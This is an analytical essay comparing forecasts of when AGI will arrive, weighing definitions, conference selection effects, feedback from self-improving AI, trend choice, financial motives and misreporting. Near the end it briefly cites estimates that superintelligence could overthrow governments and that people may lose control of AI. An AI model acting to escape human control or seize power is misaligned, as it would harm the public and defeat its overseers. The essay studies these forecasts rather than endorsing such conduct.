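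This can't explain everything, because the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had fixed deadlines and its participants still underestimated AI. Another reason is that AGI, under most definitions, requires success at every kind of mental task, so it can't arrive until AI masters the hardest one. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and a forecaster expects AI to master them all in 2030. If AI masters nine in 2027 and the last in 2040, the forecast was three years too late for those nine but ten years too early for AGI.

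The two sets of forecasts also come from different periods. Early forecasts about particular tasks, such as Simon's about chess, often predicted success too soon as well. Moravec recalls that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations per second for some 35 years, until around 1990. The founders of the field were predicting rapid progress, but the hardware available to them barely improved. Recent forecasters have instead underestimated progress, while companies were buying enormous amounts of computing power.

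### Which forecasts people remember and score

The published record probably contains too many early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues, among other reasons, that someone who expects AI in ten years has more cause to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. People also record predictions unevenly. For example, an early version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction, but not Kapor's. AI Impacts estimates that such biases make the median published date less than ten years earlier than the median in surveys.

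Optimists' tendency to enter the field probably has a larger effect. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* finds that AGI researchers give dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers do. Some of that difference may come from real knowledge, so two decades is closer to an upper limit on the bias than to an estimate of it.

Early sceptics seldom appear in lists of predictions, because most gave no date. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. Shannon and Pierce were right about the following decades, but their statements were too vague to score.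 In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found the same problem in long-range forecasts generally.

Recent scoring is also biased, because forecasters need questions with clear answers and so ask about tests that a computer can mark. AI has improved fastest at that kind of task. Forecasters might have proved too optimistic in a tournament about AI's ability to manage an office or care for a toddler.

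A good record on short-term questions may not show whose AGI forecasts to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. In 2030 the institute will score a more direct test, a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

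## Why the dates differ

Musk's earliest date for AGI (2026) and Robin Hanson's median (2150) are 124 years apart. Forecasters may disagree because they define AGI differently, because only some of them expect AI to speed up its own development, or because they extend different trends. Early dates may also reflect who goes into AGI research, forecasters' financial interests, or careless reporting. Two forecasters usually differ in several of these ways at once, so measuring the effect of one cause requires comparing forecasts that are roughly alike in the others.

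### The same people, a harder question

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people do for pay, at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports the median dates by which the 164 people who finished the survey thought there was a 50% chance of this happening.

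| Share of paid tasks | Many specialised AIs together | One broadly capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (2051) |
| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

Raising the share of tasks AI must be able to do from 50% to 99% moved the forecast date back by 40 years. Respondents expected going from 90% to 99% to take 25 years, as long as reaching 90% in the first place. Requiring a single AI to do everything, which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, made much less difference. Fifteen respondents gave waits of more than 5,000 years for 99% of tasks, which the team read as "never", but only five did so for 50%.

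The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in the AI Impacts survey is larger, but different people answered the two questions. Forecasts by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, show a smaller gap. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expected AI to take over all remote work in about 20 years, or around 2045. On a podcast the same year, he expected US economic growth to pass 5% a year between 2055 and 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

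Different definitions of AGI can therefore explain much of the gap between the forecasts of company heads, who mostly mean mental work, and those from surveys that include physical work. They can't explain Robin Hanson's forecast of 2150, because the question he answered also left out physical skills.

### The same question, three forecasters

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra compared their forecasts of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject.

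| Forecaster | Median wait | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

Erdil's own account explains most of the 27-year gap between his forecast and Cotra's. She and Kokotajlo used models that estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, looking back in thirty years, he would think such a model had captured most of what mattered. He said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had fully trusted it. If the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he assumed the long wait typical of technologies that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

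Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ by nine years because they disagreed about details within the model. Kokotajlo thought AGI would need far less computing power to train than Cotra did, and she expected more tedious work in turning a clever AI into something useful. He conceded that he had underestimated that work but thought it would add only a few years.

By late 2026 the gap had shrunk by more than half. Erdil's date has moved from 2063 to 2045 and then to 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that at the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for a narrower milestone, AI that replaces a company's programmers, was late 2029. He now again expects the decisive events in 2027. The comparison is rough because the questions were not identical. If Erdil's 2040 date covers physical jobs as well as remote ones, his view has changed even more than the 23-year shift indicates.

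### The debate of November 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, met again in a podcast episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo said there was a better than even chance that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029. Erdil's figure was around 20%, though he himself said 10% to 20% over the next three years.

Erdil and Kokotajlo both traced the difference to their views on a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data more efficiently, the improved AI finds further improvements, and the loop continues until ten years of progress fit into something like six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this will happen. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated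 in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a great deal after that.

Their medians make the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose a software explosion would bring full automation by the end of 2029, and that Erdil gives it a 15% chance. Suppose also that he spreads the remaining probability evenly over the years from 2030, at the rate that produces his median of 2040. The table shows how his median shifts if he changes only the chance of an explosion.

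| Chance of a software explosion by the end of 2029 | Median date for full automation |
|---|---|
| 15% | 2040 |
| 30% | 2037 |
| 45% | 2032 |
| 55% | Before 2030 |

If the chance is above 50%, his median must fall before 2030, whatever he believes about the other futures. This one belief can therefore account for the whole gap of more than a decade between the two men's dates. Patel says they agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even the lower one was high enough to need a plan.

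Other well-informed people's forecasts fall in between. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

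Patel's forecast for superintelligence moved at least several years earlier when he changed his mind about feedback. Earlier this year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says that three months of argument and of watching AI improve at checkable work persuaded him to expect it by 2030 at the latest, and plausibly by 2027.

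### Limits on computing and experiments

Erdil's main objection to the feedback loop is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most would be waiting to run experiments. He adds that many important advances seem to work only at large scale, so small experiments may not reveal them. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) cites as examples the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network at a time. An automated researcher with a small budget might have tested either one and rejected it.

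Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the dispute to how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, software twice as efficient does twice as much of it, and the first doubling takes six months.

| Software doublings per doubling of effort | Time for each new doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain |
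|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% less than the one before | About 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the one before | About 510 years |

A shortage of chips for experiments lowers the number. So two people can agree on almost everything about AI today, differ modestly over this number, and reach dates centuries apart. Forethought notes that AI companies have the data needed to settle such questions, and argues for making it public.

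Erdil also thinks AI will need a lot of computing just to do people's jobs. Computers beat people by a factor of billions at arithmetic, he estimates, but by only about a thousand at translation and less than ten at work such as researching a report online. He expects that advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that human brains are good at. He therefore looks for the date when the world's AI chips match all human brains together. He assumes 10^15 operations per second for each brain, a tenth of Kurzweil's 2005 figure:

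8 billion brains × 10^15 = 8 × 10^24 operations per second

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21, a two-thousandth of that. He calculates that twenty years of falling prices and spending of $10 trillion a year would buy more than enough. But if the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2025, it would reach the required amount around early 2034, so his later date depends on growth slowing down.

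### Missing skills and physical work

Even with enough chips, AI would have to do a researcher's whole job. Erdil argued in 2025 that real workplaces are messy, so automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, disagrees because AI research has measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu replied that defining a measure a model can't cheat is most of the work. Patel answers that a breakthrough made for one purpose tends to help with others. For example, engineers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

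Patel shows why measurable progress is possible, but not that AI can choose a good direction for itself. Two models failed Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method even though they, too, had a clear target.

Transfer learning, the ability to apply what one has learned to something new, was the most important skill in the 2023 dialogue. A person who has played many racing games soon picks up a strategy game, whereas an AI may need extensive new training. All three forecasters said a big improvement in transfer learning would move their forecasts substantially earlier. Cotra thought developers could work around this weakness by training AI directly on AI research. Kokotajlo now expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates, which assumes that AI can automate research before it has overcome them.

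Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by next year. How the AI learns the games will matter more than whether it can beat them. Its success would answer one of his oldest objections if it learned each game in an afternoon, but not if it needed months of special training for each.

The two men differ less over physical work. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. Superhuman expertise doesn't require robots, but full automation does, and cost may be a bigger obstacle to it than ability. Robots can already do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). But they can compete with people on price in only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

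The programmer Jeff Kaufman thinks disagreement about work away from computers is a big part of why people expect different rates of change. In *Teleoperated Humans* (2026), he argues that AI doesn't need robots to do this work, because it can tell people what to do, as satellite navigation already does for drivers. A novice might repair a boiler by following an AI's instructions through an earpiece. This could change physical work quickly, but it wouldn't satisfy a definition of AGI that requires machines to work unaided.

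### Which past to extend

A forecaster who relies on trends still has to choose one. Erdil tried several in April 2025, using the same milestone for each. He estimated that AI could do all the world's remote work when the industry earned about $20 trillion a year, roughly what employers pay people for that work. He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount.

| Trend | Wait for full automation of remote work |
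|---|---|
| Revenue keeps growing exponentially | 7 to 8 years |
| Revenue growth slows by about 30% with each doubling | About 20 years |
| Revenue keeps rising by $20 billion a year every quarter, as it had since early 2023 | About 250 years |

The last figure comes from dividing $20 trillion by $20 billion, which gives 1,000 quarters. Erdil rejected it as far too pessimistic and chose the middle option, partly because internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold. The choice is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which history AI resembles. Robin Hanson's forecasts are also sensitive to this kind of choice, as his two methods give dates more than a century apart.

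Kokotajlo objected in 2023 to adding time to a trend just because projects tend to run late. He argued that nobody looks at the steady improvement of computer chips and then halves its future slope to allow for bad planning. He is right when the trend already includes the usual delays. But part of Erdil's worry was that the trend might be measuring the wrong thing, which is possible even if the curve is smooth.

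Which historical precedent a forecaster chooses also depends on whether they expect feedback, with AI improving itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to spread through the economy as a "normal technology", which would change how people work slowly. But *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says this holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. People who are optimistic about technology in general can also be sceptical about self-improving AI. Ramez Naam, who foresaw cheap solar power long before most people did, is sceptical about it in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026).

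### Who goes to an AGI conference

One of the three conferences in the 2018 survey was about human-level AI and included the annual AGI meeting that Goertzel had started. The other two covered AI more broadly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared the answers after allowing for each person's job, region and gender. For a single AI that can do 99% of paid tasks, attending the human-level AI conference changed the logarithm of the median wait by −0.774. If these are natural logarithms, the default in the software the team used, the wait shrinks to:

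e^(−0.774) ≈ 46%

Someone at this conference would have predicted about 23 years where a similar person at the other conferences predicted 50. Attendees at this conference were also more confident, with about half as many years between their 10% and 90% dates.

The result supports the idea that AGI research attracts people who expect AGI soon, but it would look the same if people learned from working on AGI that it was close, or if colleagues talked one another into early dates. Separating these explanations would require surveying students before they chose a field and again some years later. The difference is also an average, and all the recorded characteristics together explain less than 8% of the variation in the answers, so the conference somebody attended is a poor guide to that person's date.

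### Money and early dates

Many of the people who give early dates would profit if others believed them. Investors pay more for a company that might build AGI in two years than for one that might take thirty. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), the blogger invertedpassion warns that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and so has a reason to show that its progress is accelerating. Marcus suspects a similar motive behind Musk's forecasts.

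Having a motive to change a forecast does not prove that someone did so. Convincing evidence would be a founder's dates moving earlier before each fundraising round with no major advance in AI to explain the change, or private documents giving later dates than the public ones. No published study seems to have looked for either pattern.

People also invest, found companies and take jobs because they already expect AGI soon. Legg had published forecasts of AGI in the 2020s before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Kurzweil chose 2029 more than a decade before he joined Google. Their later jobs can't have caused those forecasts, though a salary or shares might discourage someone from abandoning a forecast.

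The dates also don't line up neatly with financial interest. Kokotajlo, whose date is among the earliest, runs a nonprofit, according to 80,000 Hours. Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett founded a start-up, Mechanize, to help automate the entire economy while believing that AGI was relatively far off, as Mowshowitz observes in *You Better Mechanize*. They had the same stake in the company, yet Barnett expected rapid US growth by 2035 to 2040, twenty years before Erdil did.

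Todd found that developments company leaders predicted within six months took six to 18 months. If their longer forecasts slip in the same proportion, AGI predicted "in two years" would take two to six, so financial interest could explain an error of roughly four years at most. Ordinary overconfidence alone could produce an error that large.

### How "might" becomes a date

Reporters and readers drop qualifications from forecasts, as they did with Musk's "might" for the end of 2026, and sometimes forecasters drop their own. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The title stayed the same after his median had moved later.

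The same group headlined its November update with the claim that the intelligence explosion looks like it "will happen in 2027 after all", but Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at only 35% to 65%, even if nobody deliberately slows development much. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he thinks people will probably lose control of AI in that time unless the companies slow down substantially.

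Each omission usually costs a year or two, but quoting the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 without its condition costs about seven.

### Ranking the causes

| Cause | Comparison | Years it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of past trend | Robin Hanson's two methods; Erdil with and without full trust in computing models | 27 to more than 100 |
| Definition of AGI | The same people asked about 50% and 99% of paid tasks | About 40 |
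| Selection | Attendees of different AI conferences in 2018 | About 27 on a 50-year forecast |
| Feedback | Erdil's median with Kokotajlo's chance of a software explosion | More than 10 |
| Reporting | A mode or a conditional date quoted as a median | Up to about 7 |
| Financial interest | Company leaders' short forecasts against events | Up to about 4, unproven |

These figures overlap, so they can't be added up. A person who attends AGI conferences is also more likely to trust recent trends and to expect AI to improve itself. The order also depends on which forecasters are compared. Selection that halves the expected wait removes 25 years from a 50-year wait but only two from a four-year wait. Among people who already expect AGI by 2040, feedback probably matters most.

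Differences of definition and reporting would disappear if everyone named the same milestone and quoted one another in full. Selection and financial interest may explain why a person holds a belief, but they don't make it false. The real disagreement, over feedback and the choice of trend, is largely about whether AI will soon speed up its own development so much that earlier technologies stop being a useful guide. This dispute puts Kokotajlo and Erdil, who have seen much the same evidence, at least 30 percentage points apart on what will happen in the next three years.
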